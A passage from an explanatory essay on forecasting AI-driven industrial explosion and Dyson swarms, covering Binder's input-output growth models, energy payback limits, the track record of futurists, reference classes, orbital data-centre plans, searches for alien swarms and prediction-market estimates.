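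If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Thirty doublings, enough to turn 100,000 robots into 100 trillion, take just under six years. Without the acceleration, they would take 30 years. Davidson and Hadshar choose 100 trillion because 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power that many robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does.

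The doubling time is only a few hours by the end of this calculation. If the cost of robots halves with every doubling instead of every third one, the doubling time falls below a second. No factory could build a robot that fast, so the cost trends must stop at some point. Davidson and Hadshar therefore use animal populations to estimate a maximum speed. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains because bacteria, which double faster, may be too simple to build complex machines.

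But these animals are weak evidence about factories, which would have to make motors, chips and steel from rock. The figure of days or weeks is therefore an estimate of what might be possible, and is no evidence of when anyone would achieve it.

### Growth rates from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, takes a more detailed approach in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the summary of his series for general readers. He works from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed these tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

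A small example shows how such a table gives a growth rate. Suppose an economy has only two industries, machinery and electricity, and labour is free. Making $100 of machinery a year requires $50 of machines and $20 of electricity, and supplying that electricity requires $60 of equipment. In total, $110 of equipment produces $100 of new equipment a year, so the economy can grow at about 91% a year. If the owners reinvest everything continuously, it doubles in about nine months.

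If electricity were free, only the $50 of machines would be needed and the economy would double in about four months. If a tenth of all equipment wore out each year, the doubling time would rise from nine months to about ten. So the growth rate depends on how long equipment lasts and how much of it every supplier needs, as well as on the factories that make the final product.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using 2017 data, and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. With free labour and factories running their present hours, the economy doubles in 1.1 years. The table shows results for factories that run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, as he adds other costs one at a time.

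| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computer chips to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Time to build factories and install equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Goods and services for people to consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots and chips has little effect on how fast the economy doubles, because they are cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about 18 months, not counting the remaining costs.

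Growth is much slower today because people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and because there would be no one to staff extra factories. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to about 20%. Binder calls his estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology, but it is also the fastest growth possible with 2017 methods. Growth would be slower if owners reinvested less or still needed human workers.

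### Starting from today's economy

An economy built for consumers could not switch immediately to making machines. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take if full automation arrived today and living standards did not fall. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they are small today. Electricity and other utilities would grow most slowly because they are already large and need expensive equipment. If owners saved half of the economy's output and new equipment took six months to start operating, energy output would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3 years.

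The result makes Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain within a few years look optimistic. In Binder's model, even an economy with robots for every job needs more than six years to quadruple its energy output under those assumptions. AI-directed workers could increase output faster only by getting several times as much from each unit of energy. Binder's calculation leaves out such efficiency gains, so it does not rule them out.

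Part 3 of the series models a robot economy that can use both existing and older production methods, and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Many older factories used more workers and less machinery for the same output, which would suit an economy with cheap robot labour. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it could be built with less equipment. Owners would also choose cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years would spend most of its life in an economy vastly larger than the one it was built in.

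### Building delays and energy payback

Growth this fast makes every delay more costly. Binder illustrates the problem with an economy in which new equipment starts work after a delay of τ years. If the growth rate without any delay would be a, the actual rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Suppose machines could double every four months without delays (a is 2 per year), but new factories take six months to start work. The machines then double about every seven months. If better technology makes them ten times as productive, a rises to 20. Without the delay they would double in under two weeks, but with it they take about ten, so the tenfold improvement speeds up growth only threefold.

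Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate holds only if builders also shorten the time that concrete takes to set, furnaces take to heat up and parts take to arrive. One way to do that is to make everything smaller. A reader of Binder's series estimated that factories five times smaller in each dimension could double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes speed up as they shrink. The same reader named ovens and electric motors among the exceptions.

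Energy also limits growth. The energy payback time, T, is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. Even if nothing else limited growth, the growth rate could not exceed 1/T, so the doubling time could not be shorter than about 0.69T. Solar farms with a payback time of one year could therefore double no faster than about once every eight months.

In Binder's model of an all-electric economy that runs on present-day solar panels, electricity has the longest payback time of any industry, at about 1.6 years, and the economy as a whole takes about 17 months to double. Most of a modern panel's material is there to make it last for decades. Binder sketches a solar system made of thin plastic film that lasts only a year, with iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. This system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Allowing for the factories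 that make it and the time needed to build them, it could double in 16 days at best.

This is a better basis for doubling times of weeks than fruit flies, because it starts from known materials and the energy needed to make them. But it depends on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and it covers only energy. Binder accepts that the number of robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains, might grow more slowly.

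### How economists and other critics respond

Economists' forecasts are usually far lower. Binder mentions a widely cited analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder argues that anyone making such a forecast is in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. The economist Anton Korinek, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, takes the possibility seriously. He expects a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, because about two thirds of output now pays for labour and AI could replace that labour.

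A growth model from the research organisation RAND complicates Binder's argument. In one of its scenarios, covering 2025 to 2045, AI agents might reach AGI, yet the economy grows only 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to growth of 2% a year, that would mean a doubling time of about 12 years. RAND does not present the scenario as a prediction, and it measures growth differently from Binder, who tracks physical output because GDP could mislead when prices collapse. Even so, someone can expect AGI without expecting annual doubling. The result depends heavily on how much of the work machines take over, and how quickly.

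Regulation could slow the process or stop it. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and that a country that refused would fall behind those that allowed it. Shulman makes a similar point about building restrictions, which have made housing very expensive in New York and San Francisco, while China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly. These replies show that countries would be strongly tempted to allow automation. They are less convincing about timing, because only a few places can make the most advanced chips, so a small group of governments could delay everyone else.

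Raw materials look like a small problem at first. Mining is about 1% of American output, and Binder estimates that declining ores would barely slow the first several doublings. Oil is the exception, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. At expected 2030 costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half.

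However, these estimates only go up to an economy about ten times today's size, or between three and four doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that by then, copper miners would be close to having to extract the metal from ordinary rock, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, could replace copper in most wiring. A reader added that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Engineers might find substitutes for those too, but someone who predicts 20 or 30 doublings needs to say what they are.

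Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people don't need a new car every other day. For the early years, Binder answers that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times present output, which again covers between three and four doublings. Other readers suggested that later demand might come from an arms race between governments or an ideological movement trying to remake the world. The first reader replied that these were specific scenarios and not the normal result of economic growth, which seems right. The further a forecast goes beyond what people would want to buy, the more it depends on who controls the machines and what those in control want.

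Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that AI would have learned the remaining tasks by then. The argument is weaker if the freed workers can't readily learn the remaining job, such as repairing a chip-making machine that only a few hundred specialists understand.

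Slow experiments are less of an obstacle to annual doubling than to the faster growth that might follow, because Binder's estimate for existing methods assumes no new research. Robots whose numbers double in weeks would need new designs and processes, which engineers would have to build and test. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a shortage of experimental equipment could hold back some technologies until the industrial explosion has begun. Other technologies could then speed up as more laboratories opened.

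### When machines could maintain themselves

All these growth models assume machines that can do essentially every job in the supply chain. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon such machines could exist, and about whether today's robots are limited mainly by their AI or their hardware. Cotra thinks AI is the bigger limit. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, so a large improvement in AI could make many existing robots useful.

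Lee thinks robot bodies are a long way off too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots. He is cautious partly because of Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements. When he wrote about them six years earlier, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. They still haven't, although the company has grown a great deal.

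Binder is more optimistic than Lee about robot hands. He points out that amputees farm and weld with simple hooks, and that factories could redesign tools to fit directly onto a robot's arm. This answers part of Lee's objection, but not his point about durability. Binder's $30,000 robot earns about $5,000 a week. If it broke down every week, as in one of Lee's examples, it would be worth using only if each repair cost less than $5,000.

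Lee also raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would have a strong financial reason to train AI on those skills beforehand, and that very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where profits are large, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on. She expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work.

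They largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Cotra would track improvements in robot hands, the number of humanoid robots produced, and how well robots handle unfamiliar situations. She would also like someone to map the whole chain that keeps AI running, from mines to power stations, and count how many people it still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

Lee would watch the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots. He thinks companies will usually prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. He would take rapid progress in robotics without many humanoid robots as a sign that people remain essential. A sharp rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots, even ones with poor hands, would persuade him that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon.

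### From annual doubling to planets

Annual doubling would transform the Earth within a couple of decades. An economy that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years and close to Freitas's waste-heat limit of about nine doublings of energy use. Shulman expects this limit to push industry into space, where sunlight is far more plentiful.

A Dyson swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light would supply about 200 billion times as much energy as people use now. Reaching that would take between 37 and 38 doublings, or about 38 years at one doubling a year and about 75 years at one every two years. Taking Mercury apart would require 48 doublings, so it would take longer.

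These dates assume that industry in space could grow as fast as industry on Earth, and none of the models provides evidence for that. Binder's tables describe American factories with air, cooling water, roads and nearby suppliers, and no government has equivalent data for mines on Mercury. The calculations for minerals and consumer demand also stop after about four doublings, long before the roughly 28 that would have to happen away from Earth.

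The models also don't estimate how likely these scenarios are. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post introducing an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood". A doubling time of one or two years is a reasonable starting assumption for a forecast conditional on full automation and heavy reinvestment. Forecasters need another source for the probability of full automation, and Cotra and Lee disagree widely about the closely related question of when AI could maintain itself.

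## Evidence from past forecasts, present projects and astronomy

Forecasters can look for a probability in the record of earlier forecasts. Since the 1940s people have predicted space colonies, robot explorers and automated factories, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### How three science-fiction writers did

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who had thought seriously about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to find and score their predictions.

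Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and left out their fiction. Its staff and contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to base it on. When a writer gave no date, Arb usually assumed the average horizon of that writer's dated predictions. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

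| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous cases | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky found Asimov's forecasts impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre as a group but not clueless. He expects today's forecasts about AI to do better, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on some of them and state how confident they are.

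A hit rate near 50% means little unless we know how likely the predictions were to come true. The difficulty ratings are meant to account for this, but people assigned them decades later and didn't always agree. In 1964, Clarke predicted that satellites would let us contact friends anywhere on Earth. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult and then lowered the rating to 3, "speculative but on trend", while Karnofsky still thinks it was impressive. The first communications satellites were already in orbit when Clarke made the prediction, which supports the lower rating.

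### Why another reviewer found far fewer hits

Dan Luu, a software engineer, chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and graded their predictions as written. None of the futurists scored above 10%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%, on a list that one of his business partners had cited as evidence that he was right 86% of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read.

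Much of the gap comes from the scoring. Armstrong, who co-wrote the Mercury paper, asked volunteers to rate 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu objects that the volunteers skipped different questions, so adding up their ratings is meaningless. He averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, and only three predictions came out closest to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzes the data without the nine volunteers who skipped the most predictions. It also finds three true predictions by the average rating, but six by the median and 14 by the most common rating, so Kurzweil's score ranges from 3% to 13% depending on the method.

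Luu also counts a near miss as a miss. If we count every case in Arb's third column as wrong, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu would be less harsh on those cases, since he would leave out the truly ambiguous ones. But he would reject many of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, which Luu doesn't regard as a prediction.

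The forum reply argues that near misses deserve partial credit. Someone who predicts in 1960 that an unlikely event will happen in 2010 is wrong if it happens in 2011, but much less wrong than someone who predicts it for 1965 and is still waiting. For planetary disassembly, how much credit a near miss deserves depends on the decision the forecast informs. A forecast that was ten years early would still be useful to a reader asking whether to take disassembly seriously this century, but not to one choosing between 2040 and 2060.

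Arb's scoring has had one small independent check. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in a single Asimov article. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions both found. However, its scores were generally harsher at first, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's, so the agreement is only weak support for Arb's scoring.

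The two reviewers also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true, while Luu asked which methods work and found that futurists who extended exponential curves did badly. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the real figures were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. A small error in a growth rate becomes large after many doublings, and getting from today's robots to a Dyson swarm would take dozens of doublings.

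Predicting a trend correctly may not be enough either. In 1998 Patrick Dixon, a business writer, correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Someone who correctly predicts the price of robots could make a similar mistake about what their owners will build.

Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon, got about half of his 2004 predictions about computing right. Luu picked these people from memory, which he admits may bias the comparison. Nobody has taken a planet apart, but forecasters can ask experts on solar factories, rocket launches and metal refining about those parts of the job.

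### What the wider record can and cannot tell us

Other studies give a similar spread. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were right. Kurzweil's predictions for ten years ahead were right about as often as they were wrong, but his predictions for 20 years ahead were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti called the accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 "respectably high".

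In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser explains why such studies are less informative than they seem. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't define "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to score, and was about 10 parts per million too high. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90%. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as claiming between 90 and 95%.

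Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities. But the forecasts he called long-term in his 2005 results mostly covered three to five years, so they provide little evidence about how well people can forecast events in 2060.

So the record of past forecasts gives no reason to assign planetary disassembly a probability near 45%. The writers chose what to predict, and most of their predictions were about much smaller changes. The record does support widening any range of dates, because confident forecasters have often been wrong about timing.

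### Successes and failures of the same kind

Tsiolkovsky's calculations about rocket fuels and Clarke's about satellites led to correct forecasts. The physicist Gerard O'Neill also did careful calculations for large rotating space habitats. In 1981 he wrote that a modest fleet of reusable vehicles from the 1990s could carry several hundred million people a year to space and back, and he expected many space colonies by about 2010. Fewer than a thousand people have ever been to space, and none has lived in a colony like those he described.

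O'Neill was wrong about how soon launches would become cheap and how much people would spend on his space habitats, though no one has shown that the habitats are impossible. Clarke made similar mistakes. In 1949 he expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, and in 1960 he imagined factories that would use fusion power to extract metals from seawater before the end of the century.

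Forecasts of nanotechnology have also proved too early. Kurzweil expected it to be everywhere by 2019, with computers made from carbon nanotubes. These failures are a reason not to treat a plausible design as a sign that the machine will be built soon, though they don't show whether advanced nanotechnology is possible.

Project Plowshare is one of the closest precedents for a technology that reshapes landscapes. The United States government started it in 1957, partly to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. Its Sedan test in 1962 moved about 12 million tons of Nevada soil and left a crater nearly 400 metres wide. The method worked for excavation but also spread radioactive fallout, and the government decided to close the programme in the 1970s without having dug a harbour or a canal.

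Lists of successful forecasts, including Epoch AI's, are misleading unless someone has also counted the failures. SF Encyclopedia describes how science-fiction fans celebrate lucky guesses such as H. G. Wells's 1903 story about tanks and 1914 story about atomic bombs. Ten successful engineering forecasts would be a 50% success rate if people made 20 forecasts in total, but only 2% if they made 500. To find the actual rate, someone would have to list every engineering forecast from a given period without knowing which ones succeeded.

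Epoch AI argues that its proposed studies of future technology are easier than ordinary futurism because they only have to find a workable route, not predict a date. The examples above fit that argument, since Tsiolkovsky and Clarke found workable routes, while O'Neill and Kurzweil got dates wrong. But the examples are few and hand-picked, and it is hard to judge whether a route would work when nobody has followed it.

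### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts are often too low as well. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and by the end of 2024 it had roughly 2,000 gigawatts, about eight times the projection for 2030. The agency's figures implied that capacity would double about every six years, but it doubled about every two years and four months.

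The agency describes such projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, and many governments then spent more on solar power than it had assumed. The case still shows how badly an official body can underestimate a technology that is already mass-produced and getting cheaper every year. It would be a good precedent for robots if they reached that stage, but it is a weaker one for mines on Mercury because nobody has started to build them.

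Experts can also be too dismissive, even of a product that already exists. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was no chance that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. These two examples are hand-picked, as the futurists' successes were, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts underestimate new technology. They do show that an idea sounding absurd to a well-informed person is weak evidence against it.

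### How the reference class settles the answer

A forecaster who starts from past frequencies must first decide what kind of event planetary transformation is. The four classes below are all defensible, but they lead to very different starting estimates.

| Reference class | Past record | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about new technology | The three writers were right in 171 of 389 clear cases | About 44% |
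| Megaprojects | About 8.5% of large projects finish on time and on budget | Below 10% for meeting a stated schedule |
| Changes of growth regime | Two in about 10,000 years, farming and industry | About 2% per century |
| End-of-the-world predictions | None has come true | Close to zero |

The megaproject figure comes from Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. The owners of those projects had all decided to build, so forecasters can use the figure to question a schedule, such as the 31 years for Mercury, but not to judge whether anyone would begin.

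The 2% for a change of growth regime also depends on how we count. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 1,000 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Farming lasted for around ten doublings and industry has already had more, so another change looks overdue if we count in doublings. Hanson calculates that if it resembled the last two, the world economy would then take between a week and a month to double. But a pattern drawn from two events could easily be a coincidence.

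People who dismiss extreme scenarios often compare them to failed predictions of doom. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, Luu recounts, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". This record is a good reason to distrust forecasters who keep moving their dates, but it is a poor guide to the probability of human extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find that extinction has never happened. This problem doesn't apply to planetary disassembly in general, since people on Earth could be alive to see machines take Mercury apart.

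If a forecaster uses only one of these classes, that choice will largely determine the forecast. It makes more sense to use each class for the part of the question it resembles: the growth record for how often economies speed up, megaprojects for delays, and past technology forecasts for how far off a date may be. None of the classes includes a case of anyone dismantling a planet, so the final forecast will still depend on the argument for why machines would do it.

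### What companies plan to put in orbit

The lowest step on the scale is the only one that companies are working on now. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to run its AI chips on solar-powered satellites that exchange data by laser. The project's research paper describes a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a circle one kilometre in radius. Google planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. Google estimates in the paper that launch prices might fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that launching such a system could then cost about as much per year as the electricity for a similar data centre on the ground.

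SpaceX's plan is far bigger. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites between 500 and 2,000 kilometres above the Earth. In the application, SpaceX calls the constellation a first step towards a civilisation that can use all of the Sun's power. However, SpaceX has a history of asking for far more satellites than it has launched. Its earlier filings covered about 42,000 satellites for its Starlink internet network, which had fewer than 10,000 working satellites in January 2026.

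To compare these plans with a Dyson swarm, suppose every satellite produced 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as the International Space Station's solar panels. Google's cluster would then produce about 8 megawatts, and SpaceX's full constellation of a million satellites would produce 100 gigawatts. A swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light would produce nearly 18 orders of magnitude more power than Google's cluster and between 13 and 14 more than SpaceX's constellation. The constellation's power would have to double 45 times to match the swarm's.

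The satellites would also do little to test the hardest part of the larger project, which is making equipment in space from local materials. People would build the satellites on Earth from parts made by thousands of suppliers, then launch them. A small factory on the Moon that made working solar panels from local rock would produce far less power than the satellites, but it would be better evidence that a Dyson swarm could be built.

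### Searches for swarms around other stars

We might be able to see a Dyson swarm built by another civilisation. Collectors that absorb starlight warm up and give off infrared light, so a star with a large swarm would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared. Dust around a young star can look much the same, and so can a distant galaxy directly behind a star.

Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, has carried out one of the largest searches for Dyson spheres. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported that they had checked about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years, using data from three telescope surveys. They found seven small, cool stars with more infrared light than they could explain. Later that year Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources very close in the sky to three of the seven, and suggested that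 dusty background galaxies were supplying the infrared. In 2025 sharper radio images of one candidate showed what looks like a giant black hole pulling in matter at the centre of a distant galaxy. A search of five million stars should turn up a few such chance alignments.

If all seven turn out to have natural explanations, the search will have found no swarms among five million stars. When a search of *N* stars finds none, the true share of stars with swarms is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, which here means fewer than one in 1.7 million. This assumes that the search would have detected every swarm of the kind it was looking for. The team modelled swarms that cover at least 10% of their star, so the search could easily have missed one that caught 1% of the light.

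Astronomers have also looked for civilisations that have spread across whole galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could. In 2015, Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that, among about 100,000 infrared-bright galaxies, none appeared to contain a civilisation turning more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight into waste heat. This rules out almost total use of starlight in those galaxies, but they could still contain many ordinary swarms.

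Abandoned swarms may not last long enough for us to find them. Centauri Dreams explains Lacki's estimate that the typical time before a collector is hit is about one orbital period divided by the share of the sky around the star that the swarm covers. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, where an orbit takes 88 days, collectors in a swarm with 1% coverage would typically be hit within about 24 years after their orbits became disordered. Each crash produces fragments that cause more crashes, until only dust and gas are left.

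If a swarm survived for a million years in a galaxy ten billion years old, about 10,000 civilisations would have had to build one for us to expect a single example today. This explanation works only if the builders disappear or stop maintaining their swarms. Machines that could take a planet apart and copy themselves might also be able to replace broken collectors for a very long time. Centauri Dreams reports that Lacki considers this possibility but doubts that repair and recycling would be perfectly efficient.

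### What an empty sky says about us

The lack of visible Dyson swarms is evidence about what advanced civilisations build only if other civilisations exist. Some people argue that no civilisation ever builds a swarm, because the galaxy would otherwise be full of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that there may well be no other civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the lack of any sign of life elsewhere.

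Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying their best guesses for several factors, such as the share of planets where life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use a simple example to show why this is misleading. Suppose there are nine factors, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. With the middle value of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100. An empty galaxy then looks practically impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has about a 21% chance of being empty, because a few very low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

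The factors that determine how common intelligent life is are very uncertain, especially how easily life begins. Using ranges for these factors that reflect present scientific knowledge, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the probability that we are alone in our galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. Critics can dispute the ranges, since nobody has seen life begin. But there is still a substantial chance that we are alone as long as some of the factors could be extremely small.

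Seeing no swarms is strong evidence against swarm-building only for forecasters who were already confident that civilisations able to build swarms exist within view. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that such civilisations usually build large swarms, and think we would see any that existed. If the forecaster also gives a 60% chance that no such civilisation exists within view, seeing nothing lowers the 50% to about 38%. If the forecaster was instead 99% sure that at least one exists, the 50% falls to 1%.

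Finding even one swarm would be much more informative. It would prove that such a structure can be built and that somebody chose to build it, although we still would not know how long the work took.

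## What surveys, tournaments and prediction platforms report

Direct estimates of the probability of a Dyson swarm range from 0.3% to 40%, largely because people were answering different questions.

### Three questions about a Dyson swarm

In July 2024 will_aldred, a user of the forecasting platform Metaculus, posted the question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* Anyone with an account can enter a probability, and Metaculus combines the entries into a community prediction. In December 2024 the community prediction was 1%, with 37 forecasters and a displayed range of 0.1% to 10%. By November 2025 it had fallen to 0.3%, with 46 forecasters. With so few forecasters, a few new or revised predictions could account for the fall.

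This question is conditional on AGI having arrived and is only about whether work on a swarm has begun, so the right forecast depends heavily on what counts as beginning. SpaceX already describes its planned data-centre satellites as a first step towards using all of the Sun's power. In November 2025 Metaculus's automatic news feed listed an article about Google's orbital data centres beside the question. A forecaster who expected the eventual judge to count such a project would have to give a probability far above 0.3%.

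On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In December 2025, traders in *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* put the chance at 4% for before 2050, 12% for 2050–2074, 9% for 2075–2099 and 59% for no sphere before 2200. The question is not conditional on AGI. The structure can be a swarm, but it must capture at least 1% of the Sun's output, and at least three space agencies must confirm it.

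Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making language models behave as intended, gave the highest probabilities. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from autumn 2023, the host asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He found the wording slightly odd, because the ability would belong to a whole civilisation and depend on a lot of physical infrastructure. He took a Dyson sphere to mean one that captures about a billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is nearly half of the Sun's output and about 45 times Manifold's threshold.

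| | Metaculus | Manifold | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | Construction has begun | A swarm captures 1% of the Sun's light | An AI could build one |
| Assumption | AGI has arrived | None | None |
| Deadline | Five years after AGI | End of 2049 | 2040 |
| Probability | 0.3% | 4% | 40% |
| Who answered | 46 forecasters | About 10 traders | One researcher |

Someone could hold all three views without contradiction only if they believed that AGI will come many years before the ability to build a swarm, or that hardly anyone will use that ability promptly. Christiano expected only a couple of years between AI that does human jobs and the ability to build a Dyson sphere, so he and the Metaculus forecasters probably disagree about speed.

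Christiano also explained his 15% estimate for a Dyson sphere by 2030. To meet that date, AI would have to be able to do human jobs within three or four years of the interview, or by late 2027 at the latest. He gave about a 50% chance that AI would be smart enough by then, and about 50% that companies could put it to work without much extra engineering. Multiplying these gives 25%, which he lowered further to account for deliberate slowdowns and other delays. But he told Dwarkesh Podcast that his headline numbers were six to nine months old and "pretty made up". He added that the separate estimates would imply something like 60% by 2040, and that he didn't know whether he would endorse that or his headline figure on reflection.

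A Manifold user then opened a market on Christiano's numbers, *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* One trader asked whether the AI only had to draw up the plans or also had to control enough industry to carry them out, and the creator said it had to do both. Another remarked that humans are arguably capable already and would just take a long time. The creator disagreed but set no time limit, so two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether an AI is "capable".

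### Checking the answers against each other

The swarm question belongs to *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 Metaculus questions. Other answers in the series help explain the 0.3%. The median forecast for *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) was about 425,000 terawatt-hours a year in February 2025, roughly two and a half times present use. That is close to the figure from Binder's model for the first five years of a fully automated economy.

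The same forecasters put the chance of more than 100 million terawatt-hours at 0.4%. That averages about 11,000 terawatts, close to the extra heat that would warm the Earth by 4°C under Freitas's formula. So the forecasters consistently expect growth that is fast by present standards but far too slow for a swarm within five years. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 0.8% chance that another spacecraft would by then have overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth.

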